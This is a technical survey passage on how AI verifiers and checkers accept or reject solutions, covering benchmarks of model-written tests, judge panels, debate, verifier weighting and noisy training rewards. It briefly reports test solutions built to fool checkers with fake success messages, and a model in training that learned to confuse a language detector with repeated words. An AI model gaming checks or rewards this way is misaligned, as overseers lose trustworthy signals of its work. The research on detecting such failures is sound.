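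For software tasks, a verifier can run a test instead of using a database or reference answer. But the test may be wrong if its author misunderstands the task, and this can happen when a model writes its own tests. *VerifierBench* measures how often it does. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 tasks and asked them to write a checking program for each task.

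The tasks fall into three groups. In tool-call tasks, the program checks whether the solver called the right functions with the right values. In state tasks, it checks the effects of the solver's actions, such as changes to a shop's order records. In code tasks, it checks a proposed fix to existing software.

Each program was tested on a hidden set of 4,993 solutions. The 1,566 valid ones included the benchmark's own solution to each task, 840 versions with superficial changes and 504 that reached the goal by another route. The 3,427 invalid ones included unfinished work, missing steps, slightly wrong values and fixes that broke something else. They also included 798 attacks, nearly all designed to fool the checker, for example by printing a fake success message.

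The researchers labelled each solution by how they had built it and compared the labels with the verdicts of the benchmark's original checkers. They also deliberately altered the checkers to make sure the test solutions would reveal the change. This screening removed 45 of the 267 tasks. In 35 of the removed tasks, the original checker counted skipped tests as passes, so an established benchmark's tests can be wrong too.

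Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. The averages in the table cover all 19 models.

| Task type | Valid accepted, average | Invalid rejected, average | Valid accepted, GPT-6-astra | Invalid rejected, GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
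| Tool calls (95 tasks) | 79.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% | 90.2% |
| State (80 tasks) | 27.7% | 85.2% | 31.0% | 98.1% |
| Code (47 tasks) | 40.2% | 90.6% | 78.3% | 97.5% |

No model accepted even half of the valid solutions to the state tasks, so a low rate of accepted attacks could make a verifier look more reliable than it is. GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the attacks on state tasks, but it accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

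#### Programs that reject everything

Among nine models with detailed records, programs that rejected every solution to a task, valid or not, produced 88–96% of all false rejections.

In a separate run of GPT-6-astra, the model's 222 programs accepted on average 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones, but 75 of the programs rejected everything. Without those 75, the programs accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones. The apparent lean towards rejection therefore comes from the 75 broken programs, and the rest lean slightly towards acceptance.

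This makes the problem easier to detect than you might expect from a false rejection rate of 36%. Running each program on one solution known to be valid would identify every program that rejects everything. Without such a solution, a developer who sees only rejections can't easily tell whether the checker is broken or the solver can't do the task.

#### Checks that the tasks did not require

Yin and colleagues read selected programs that GPT-6-astra had written and found 16 that rejected valid solutions because of a condition the task never imposed. The missing tool in the banking example was one case. A program for a bug in Django, a web framework, rejected any fix that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although all four valid fixes did so. In a shopping task, another program identified office items using a keyword list that left out headphones, so it counted two items instead of three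 and rejected all nine valid solutions. Other programs accepted only one way of writing a currency or a device number.

The models had tested their programs before submitting them. In eight of the 16 cases, the tests used only solutions that already met the unnecessary condition. For example, the trial fix for the Django bug edited a different file, so it passed. More tests of the same kind would have passed too. In the other eight cases, no trial solution that should have passed did. The models submitted those programs anyway and acknowledged in their final message that this part of the testing was incomplete.

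Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort didn't solve the problem, changing J by only +0.005 in one setup and −0.013 in another. The model could run code in the task's environment 20 times per task, and at high effort it often used all 20 runs. In one setup, it ran out on 77 of 127 state and code tasks, up from 4 at lower effort. Reserving some runs for testing the finished program might help, but the researchers did not try this.

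The 16 cases show how false rejections can arise but not how common each cause is, because the researchers chose programs that had already failed. They also inferred the causes from the code and did not remove the suspect conditions to see whether the verdicts changed.

#### Newer models and different setups

Newer models generally wrote better checkers. GPT-5.1's checkers accepted 35.2% of valid solutions, about half the share that GPT-6-astra's accepted. Model size predicted checker quality less reliably. In the Doubao Seed 2.0 family, the Lite model's checkers accepted 41.1% of valid solutions, while those of the Pro model, which is marketed as stronger, accepted 27.4%.

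The software that runs the model as an agent also had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 67.7% of valid solutions in the common setup and 75.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol accepted 56.8% in the common setup and 32.3% in Codex. The setups differed in prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

### Inspecting an agent's files

Many tasks have no test that settles whether the work is good, so developers often grade the work with a rubric, a list of yes/no criteria that a verifier checks one by one. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on 24 investment-banking tasks in which an agent had to produce files such as spreadsheets and presentations. Two bankers judged each of the 2,464 criteria and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The agents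 met 66.3% of the criteria.

The researchers' own verifier, Gandalf, runs in the same environment as the agent, so it can open the original files and test the formulas in a spreadsheet. With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, its F1 was 0.864, compared with 0.852 for the best of three existing verifiers, at a fifth of the cost. With GPT-5.4 models, its advantage was more than 0.12, so the benefit of the design seems to depend on the underlying model.

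AutoRubric, one of the rival verifiers, reads a record of the agent's actions but can't open the files. It did nearly as well as Gandalf on a set of personal-productivity tasks but fell behind on the banking tasks. The lack of file access may explain this, since a record of actions can show that the agent sent an email but may not show whether a spreadsheet's formulas work.

F1 alone can't be used to tell whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient. The researchers calculate it for unmet criteria, so a false positive is a met criterion that the verifier rejects. With 66.3% of criteria met, an F1 of 0.864 could come from a verifier that rejects 12% of met criteria and accepts 6% of unmet ones, or from one that rejects 3% and accepts 20%. Replacing the underlying model could therefore change a verifier from too strict to too lenient, or the reverse, without changing its F1.

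### A formal core behind a language model

A language model can also translate an answer into a precise form and leave the verdict to fixed rules. In *DATUM*, Wang (2026) built such a system for questions about maps and places. The language model turns the question and the solver's reasoning into formal statements about locations, distances and directions. A small program then recalculates the answer and checks each step.

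One question asks for the main direction from Copenhagen's central station to the Little Mermaid statue, with north, south, east and west as the options. GPT-4o answered "north". By compass bearing, the statue lies 44.0 degrees east of due north, just within the northern sector's 45-degree limit. But the coordinates differ more in longitude than in latitude, so someone comparing them would say "east". DATUM reported that the answer was correct only by compass bearing. A verifier that compared coordinates without stating that choice would have rejected a defensible answer.

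On 585 questions answered by GPT-4o, DATUM reached a verdict in 85–87% of cases and had an F1 of 0.95 on those. Methods that relied on a language model's judgment or had the model solve the problem again scored between 0.44 and 0.81. This F1 is for detecting wrong conclusions, so a false negative means the verifier accepted a wrong conclusion.

Translating the question was a weaker part of the system than the rules. DATUM's F1 stayed at 0.95–0.96 when any of five other models translated the reasoning. When the model also had to translate the question, F1 remained at 0.95 for Gemini 4 Argon but fell to 0.86–0.89 for the other four. If the model misstates the question, the program can correctly check an answer to the wrong problem. The program can also miss an ambiguity, because it considers only the alternative meanings its developers listed.

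DATUM left about 13% of the answers undecided and gave a reason each time, such as missing map data. This avoids forced guesses, but a system that needs a yes or no still has to accept or reject those answers. Rejecting them all would raise the false rejection rate, since some are probably correct.

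## Experiments with several verifiers and repeated verdicts

Several verifiers can check the same answer, or one verifier can check it several times. The effect on false rejection depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose five verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers, and their errors are independent. If all five must accept, a correct answer passes with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so the group rejects 41% of correct answers.

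| Acceptances required | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% | 0.33 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.93 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 0.91 |
| All 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 0.59 |

A majority vote lowers both error rates. Requiring all five to accept makes an acceptance much stronger evidence that an answer is correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 1,800, compared with 17 for the majority vote. However, it also rejects two-fifths of the correct answers.

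*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a real check. A language model wrote programs that generate new competition problems and their answers. To test an answer, GPT-5 gave five verdicts, two on the program's answer and three on slightly altered ones. On 50 items that people had also judged, requiring four right verdicts out of five produced three false rejections and one false acceptance. Requiring all five produced 14 false rejections and no false acceptances.

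A majority vote also gives every verifier equal weight. If the errors are independent, the best rule multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by each verdict's likelihood ratio, as for a single verdict. Suppose one verifier has the error rates above and two weaker ones each accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the strong verifier rejects an answer and both weak ones accept it, the majority vote accepts it. But the rejection multiplies the odds by 1/8, and each acceptance multiplies them by only 1.5. If the solver is right half the time, the answer has a 22% chance of being correct.

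### How many independent verifiers a group is worth

Verifiers that make the same mistakes add less than this arithmetic suggests. To measure how much less, score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each verifier's score has variance v and the average correlation between two verifiers is ρ, the average score of k verifiers has variance

(v / k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The average score of n independent verifiers has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives

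Effective number of verifiers = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The effective number of verifiers equals the group size k when the correlation ρ is 0, and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.39 limits a group of any size to about 2.6 effective verifiers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)), while five of them were already worth 1.96.

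All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. They gave a unanimous label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

The best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% on these items. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best model requires labels. The nine models averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat a randomly picked model by about 4.5 points on average.

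The human labels probably account for some of the correlation. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. On those items, the models may share a reasonable reading that narrowly lost the human vote. But the effective number was only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two responses and the labels did not depend on a vote.

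Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers (about 0.39) than between models from the same developer (about 0.44). The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

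The task was classifying sentences, so the figure of 2.18 may not apply to checking solutions. Anyone who uses the formula for accept-or-reject verdicts should also measure the correlation separately for correct and wrong answers. Suppose nine verifiers accept every correct answer and each independently accepts half of the wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, the verifiers' pooled errors have a correlation of 1/3 because all the errors fall on wrong answers. The formula then gives 2.45 effective verifiers, but requiring all nine to accept would let through only 0.2% of wrong answers and reject no correct ones. In Kohli's study, the effective number stayed between 1.85 and 2.40 when the items were split by their correct label, so pooling does not explain the low figure there.

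### Chains of checks with shared blind spots

Aksu's formula for independent checks, described earlier, multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the same factor at every acceptance. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) replaces the single false acceptance rate with one that varies from answer to answer, because a verifier catches some wrong answers easily but accepts others nearly every time. In this model, repeated verdicts on any particular answer are independent.

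Han assumes that the solver is right half the time, that the checks accept every correct answer and an average of 30% of wrong ones, and that two verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The second check then accepts 51% of the wrong answers that passed the first. The third accepts 62% of the wrong answers that passed the earlier ones, and the sixth accepts 78%, because each check removes mostly the errors that are easy to spot.

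| Checks passed | Precision if independent | Precision if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

About two more independent checks cut the share of wrong answers tenfold. When the checks are correlated, the share eventually falls in proportion to 1/k^1.63, where k is the number of checks, so a tenfold cut takes about four times as many checks. The exponent depends on how common nearly undetectable errors are.

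If the verifier accepts some wrong answers every time, precision can never reach 100%. Let s be the share of wrong answers in this blind spot. After many checks, only those wrong answers are left, and the precision approaches

p / [p + (1 − p)s]

If a solver is right half the time and the chain of checks has a blind spot of s = 10%, an answer that passes the chain is at most 91% likely to be correct. Passing multiplies the odds of correctness by at most 1/s, which is 10 here, no matter how many checks the chain contains.

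#### When more checks make the result worse

Han then lets the acceptance rate of correct answers vary too:

Odds after k acceptances = prior odds × (average of TPR^k over correct answers) / (average of FAR^k over wrong answers)

In Han's example, each check accepts 67% of correct answers on average and 30% of wrong ones. The false rejection rates in the table follow from the distribution Han assumes.

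| Checks passed | Precision if independent | Precision if correlated | Correct answers rejected, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 33% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 75.1% | 54% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% | 67% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% | 94% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 62.3% | 99% |

Precision peaks at five checks and then falls. In this example, wrong answers that nearly always pass are more common than correct answers that nearly always pass, so a long chain eventually removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. If they were less common, more checks would keep helping. A long chain of checks may therefore not help, even if a single check has a likelihood ratio above 1.

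As with a single verifier, retrying after a rejection can't raise accuracy above the chain's precision, which falls once the chain starts to favour wrong answers. The formula therefore doesn't support Han's suggestion that false rejections only add attempts and do not affect precision when a system can retry.

A group that requires unanimity rejects fewer correct answers when its verifiers' errors are correlated. In the opening example, the group rejects 41% of correct answers because the five verifiers make errors independently. If they all rejected the same 10%, the group would also reject only 10%. But requiring unanimity wouldn't help much if they also accepted the same wrong answers.

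Two verdicts on each of a set of wrong answers are enough to measure the correlation. If a verifier accepts wrong answers 30% of the time and accepts 15.3% of them both times, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. Blind spots are much harder to measure. With five verdicts per answer, Han could barely distinguish errors that always pass, for which the ceiling is 91%, from errors that pass 97% of the time, for which it is 100%. Fifty verdicts per answer were enough to tell them apart.

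Han tested the method only on simulated data. A model fitted to eight verdicts per answer predicted a precision of 95.4% after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. But the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that the model assumes, so the test shows that the estimates work if the theory is right but doesn't show whether real verifiers follow the theory.

### Weighting verifiers with few labels

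A developer who combines many verifiers rarely has enough labelled answers to measure each one's error rate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, which estimates these rates mostly from how often the verifiers agree. Weaver combines up to 33 verifiers, some of them language models that give verdicts and others reward models that give scores.

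Weaver first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. It uses a small labelled set, about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the solver is right and to set a threshold for turning scores into verdicts. It then drops verifiers that accept or reject almost everything, which raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% in one comparison.

To estimate the error rates, Weaver assumes that verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is correct. Two verifiers then both accept an answer with probability

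p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × FAR₁ × FAR₂

Subtracting the product of their separate acceptance rates leaves the covariance of their verdicts, which simplifies to p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂. Verifiers that track the truth well therefore agree with one another more than chance predicts. With three verifiers, the three covariances determine each J:

J₁² = (C₁₂ × C₁₃) / [C₂₃ × p(1 − p)]

For example, if p is 0.5 and the covariances are C₁₂ = 0.0875, C₁₃ = 0.035 and C₂₃ = 0.025, then J₁ is 0.7, J₂ is 0.5 and J₃ is 0.2. The equations would also hold if all three J values were negative, so the method also has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance. Each verifier's TPR and FAR then follow from its J and its overall acceptance rate. Weaver fits all the pairs at once, multiplies the likelihood ratios of the verdicts on each answer and selects the answer with the highest probability of being correct.

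#### What the weighting adds

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to write 100 answers to each question. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote of the answers | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
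| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver beat the majority vote by 15.5 points and the average of ten reward models by 18.6. The second comparison overstates the value of weighting, because Weaver also used other verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver beat plain averaging by 2.4 to 10.1 points. On MATH500, the best single reward model scored 94.4%, slightly more than Weaver, although picking it requires labels.

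Kohli found almost no benefit from weighting. Weighting the nine judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and a method that estimates error rates from agreement lowered it to 70.7%. These results probably differ from Weaver's because Kohli's judges were about equally accurate, with error rates between 28% and 36%, while the accuracy of Weaver's verifiers varied by around 30 percentage points. Weighting can reduce the influence of bad verifiers, but it can't correct a mistake that all the good ones share.

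The gains also depend on the models. With Llama 3.1 8B as the solver and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 97.4% of the questions, so Weaver with these smaller verifiers achieved less than half of the possible improvement over majority voting. The results measure only how often the selected answer was correct, not how often the verifiers rejected correct answers.

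#### Where the independence assumption fails

Many of the verifiers come from the same base models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, so they probably share some mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard examples.

Shared errors harm Weaver's method more than a simple vote, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose three verifiers each have a true J of 0.5 and the solver is right half the time. If their errors are independent, the covariance between each pair of verifiers is 0.0625. If verifiers 1 and 2 share enough errors to double their covariance to 0.125, the formula estimates a J of 0.71 for each of them and 0.35 for verifier 3. Verifier 3, the only one with independent information, then gets the least weight, and the system also counts the shared verdicts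 of the other two twice.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the verifiers' scores had an average correlation of only about 0.03, which they take as a sign of diversity. But low correlation is useful only if each verifier is accurate, and accurate verifiers have to correlate with one another because they all track correctness. If the verifiers' errors were independent, an average correlation of 0.03 would mean that a typical verifier's scores correlated with correctness at only about 0.17.

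#### The distilled model

Running all the verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from a question and an answer. This cut the computation for checking by at least 97%. The model was trained on 80% of the GPQA Diamond questions and selected a correct answer for 71.8% of the rest, compared with 73.2% for the full system.

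The small model needed a lot of questions from the same benchmark. Accuracy fell to 52.7% when it trained on 20% of them and to 42.6% with 5%, about the same as taking the first answer. The distilled model is therefore a replacement for Weaver that uses little compute on questions similar to those it trained on, but there is little evidence that it works as a general verifier.

### Scoring the same answer repeatedly

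Asking one verifier several times is simpler than finding more verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the two approaches. To test repeated use of one verifier, they gave their best single verifiers five different prompts and averaged the scores.

| Scores used | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward model, one score | 94.4% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| Best reward model, five prompts | 93.2% | 55.3% | 82.5% |
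| Five best reward models | 95.4% | 64.1% | 87.3% |
| Best language-model judge, one score | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Best language-model judge, five prompts | 88.1% | 57.2% | 80.8% |
| Five best language-model judges | 93.4% | 65.2% | 85.4% |

Using five different models raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, while using five prompts lowered it on two of them. The researchers used labels to choose the best models, so a developer without labels would probably gain less.

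A single call to a verifier also produces more information than the score it outputs. The model assigns a probability to every possible score and usually outputs the most likely one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one solution a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of 14, and another a 60% chance of 15 and a 40% chance of 18. Both would ordinarily score 15, but their weighted averages are 14.6 and 16.2.

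Coarse scores often tie. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, ordinary scores tied in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues tested three improvements with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier and measured how often it scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 20 possible scores instead of the likeliest one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
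| 16 repeated evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three separate criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Averaging sixteen evaluations removed only about a tenth of the errors. This is roughly what one would expect if the verifier makes some mistakes every time, because averaging only reduces random variation between calls. Using the full set of probabilities brought a larger gain with a single call, but the model's developer has to make them available. Kwok and colleagues also describe a two-stage workaround for models without available probabilities.

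The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates, so the method compares each candidate with only a few leading ones. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. An initial round puts every candidate once in the first position and once in the second, which helps cancel any bias toward one position.

Ranking accuracy can't be converted into a false rejection rate, because a verifier may rank every pair correctly and still score all the correct answers below the acceptance threshold. The best-of-N experiments discussed earlier were limited by many answers tying for the top score. Finer scores could break these ties, but they would improve precision only if the score differences among the tied answers reflect correctness.

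### Debate among judges

In a debate, judges read one another's arguments before giving a final verdict. Cheng and colleagues tested debate on 195 candidate answers to 58 hard competition problems. Each problem had one hand-checked correct candidate and two or three wrong ones. The baseline was a single GPT-5.2 judge at low reasoning effort.

The debate used five copies of the same model as judges, with different instructions, such as to solve the problem independently, check whether a theorem applied or test boundary cases. It ran for up to five rounds, and in each round every judge had to answer an opposing claim and run a new check. The system accepted an answer only if at least three judges found positive support for it. Judges could also say the evidence was insufficient, so that uncertainty didn't count as a refutation.

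| Average of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Correct answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| False rejection rate | 48% | 36% |
| False acceptance rate | 18% | 2% |
| Problems with every candidate judged correctly, of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Debate lowered both error rates, so it did more than make the judge stricter. But it still rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Some solutions were hard to check, some judges raised mistaken mathematical objections, and in other cases the evidence was too mixed for the answer to get three votes.

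The debate used up to 25 calls per answer and the baseline used one, so the experiment can't show how much the exchange of arguments contributed. If five separate verdicts had the baseline's error rates and independent errors, a majority vote would reach a precision of about 84%, with a false rejection rate of 46%. Real verdicts from one model would be correlated, so the vote would probably do worse. Comparing the debate with 25 separate verdicts, or with one judge at high reasoning effort, would have been a better test.

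#### One model and one body of evidence

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found much less benefit when judges decided whether a text supported a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. They read the same evidence, argued for two rounds and settled most cases by majority vote. The baseline was a single GPT-5 mini judge, so the differences below reflect the choice of model as well as the debate. Abstentions count as errors.

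| Benchmark | False rejection, single judge | False rejection, debate | Change in false acceptance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 41.6% | 23.6% | +1.1 points | +8.5 points |
| RAGTruth | 16.3% | 23.1% | −10.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Composed | 99.8% | 96.2% | −0.3 points | +2.0 points |
| HaluEval | 15.9% | 13.5% | +1.3 points | +0.5 points |
| WiCE | 12.5% | 20.5% | −4.1 points | −2.0 points |
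| SciFact | 30.0% | 37.1% | +1.7 points | −4.4 points |

On VitaminC, which tests sensitivity to small changes in Wikipedia text, nearly all of the panel's improvement over the single judge came from fewer false rejections. On RAGTruth and WiCE, the panel was stricter, with fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it made more errors of both kinds. Compared with a different single judge, the panel did 1.3 points worse on VitaminC.

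Each item in the Composed benchmark joins four WiCE claims and counts as supported only if all four are. A judge that rejects 12.5% of single claims would reject 41% of these combinations if its errors were independent. The single judge rejected or abstained on nearly all of them, so independent errors on single claims cannot fully explain the result.

Ji found that arguments in the second round mostly repeated those from the first. Even when the judges stated a confidence of at least 0.9, their verdicts were right only about 58% of the time. Rewriting the sceptic's instructions raised accuracy by 5.8 points in one test and 5.0 in a repeat, but the first gain was no longer statistically significant after Ji corrected for having tried seven alternatives. Verdicts on 49 of the 120 test examples were wrong under every set of instructions.

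Both studies used copies of one model, so using a single model can't by itself explain why debate worked so much better in mathematics. The tasks may explain part of the difference. In a mathematics problem, another calculation can reveal an error without any new facts, and Cheng and colleagues required a new check in every round. When judges have already read a short passage, there may be little left to work out. The different baselines and the larger number of calls could also explain much of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show which tasks suit debate.

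## Training experiments that use verdicts as rewards or filters

When verdicts are used in training, they change the solver, so a verifier's errors can affect every answer the solver writes afterwards. Outside training, a wrong verdict usually affects only the answer being judged.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of a group of responses, often eight, to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting number, called the response's advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

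Suppose the solver is right with probability p and the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a response is correct. A correct response then earns TPR on average, a wrong one earns FAR, and the average over all responses is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FAR. Subtracting this average gives

Correct response: (1 − p) × J

Wrong response: −p × J

A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by

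J / √[raw(1 − raw)]

where raw is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. For the verifier with a J of 0.7 in the earlier worked example, this difference is 69% of its error-free value when the solver is right 30% of the time, but only 47% when it is right 90% of the time. A strong solver's rewards would hardly vary without errors, so GRPO would divide by a small number and magnify the signal. Errors add variation and remove much of that magnification.

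If J is positive, Rad and colleagues' model predicts that the solver improves and eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If J is zero, the rewards favor neither right nor wrong answers. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training. The table gives its average accuracy over five runs after two passes through the training problems.

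| J | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning well. But no model trained with errors reached 20.8%, and the runs were too short to show whether any eventually would. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is common in training, would make the shortfall permanent. The solver settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to where it started.

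#### Where J is not enough

The 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi review mostly agree that random errors slow learning. In one experiment, however, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. It reached 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, although J was higher, at 0.4.

Even random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the model's training data included the older problems, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions from their first 60%. Another is that the training algorithm amplifies behaviors the model already has. Of the 46 studies in the review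 that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so these effects could distort much of the evidence.

The way errors are grouped matters too, even when J is the same. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests its programs passed. They reversed test results in two ways, each giving a J of 0.8. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 when they reversed the results for every response in 10% of groups, and to 0.864 when they instead reversed the results for 10% of individual responses.

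Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages but doesn't affect comparisons in other groups. Individual flips can put a wrong response above a correct one in any group. However, the second result comes from only two runs, and the test set had only 90 problems.

### Which error costs more at the same J

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, the solver reached 16.0% when the verifier made only false rejections and 14.6% when it made only false acceptances. The difference is about eight of the 594 problems.

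Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory of how fast the remaining errors disappear late in training. But under that theory, a verifier that makes only false acceptances should do better in the end than one that makes false rejections. The solver's error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false rejections and 1/t if there are some, where t is training time.

The standard deviation of the rewards explains this better. If the solver is right 12.8% of the time, the verifier that makes only false rejections accepts 4% of responses, and the one that makes only false acceptances accepts 74%. Rewards vary less in the first case, so GRPO divides by a smaller standard deviation. The formula gives a difference in advantage between correct and incorrect responses of 1.56 with false rejections and 0.68 with false acceptances.

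In groups of eight, false rejection has a much smaller advantage over false acceptance, because about 73% of groups contain no accepted response and the model learns nothing from them. If every problem were equally hard, the training signal would be about 25% stronger with false rejections than with false acceptances. False rejection becomes the more harmful error once the solver is right more than half the time.

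This may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) reports the opposite result. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, whose school-level problems are much easier for such models. False rejection lowered accuracy faster than false acceptance did. Sampling more responses per problem didn't close the gap to error-free training, and each increase helped less than the one before.

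### When false rejections follow a pattern

Real verifiers tend to reject particular kinds of correct answer. To study this, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with deliberately faulty verifiers. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the correct answer.

One verifier rejected correct answers that used a common way of marking formulas. The models stopped marking formulas that way and then learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Another verifier rejected every answer written in English, so its false rejection rate started close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic after a longer delay.

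The average false rejection rate therefore overstated the eventual loss of accuracy, but it did not predict the change in behaviour. A developer who wanted answers in English would consider the Chinese answers a failure, even if they were all correct.

A solver can't avoid false rejection in the same way if the verifier rejects everything in one subject. Suppose a tenth of all correct answers are in one subject, and a verifier rejects all of those but makes no other mistakes. Its overall false rejection rate is 10% and its J is 0.9, so you would expect only a small delay in training. But within that subject J is zero, and Egashira and colleagues point out that training there can at best plateau.

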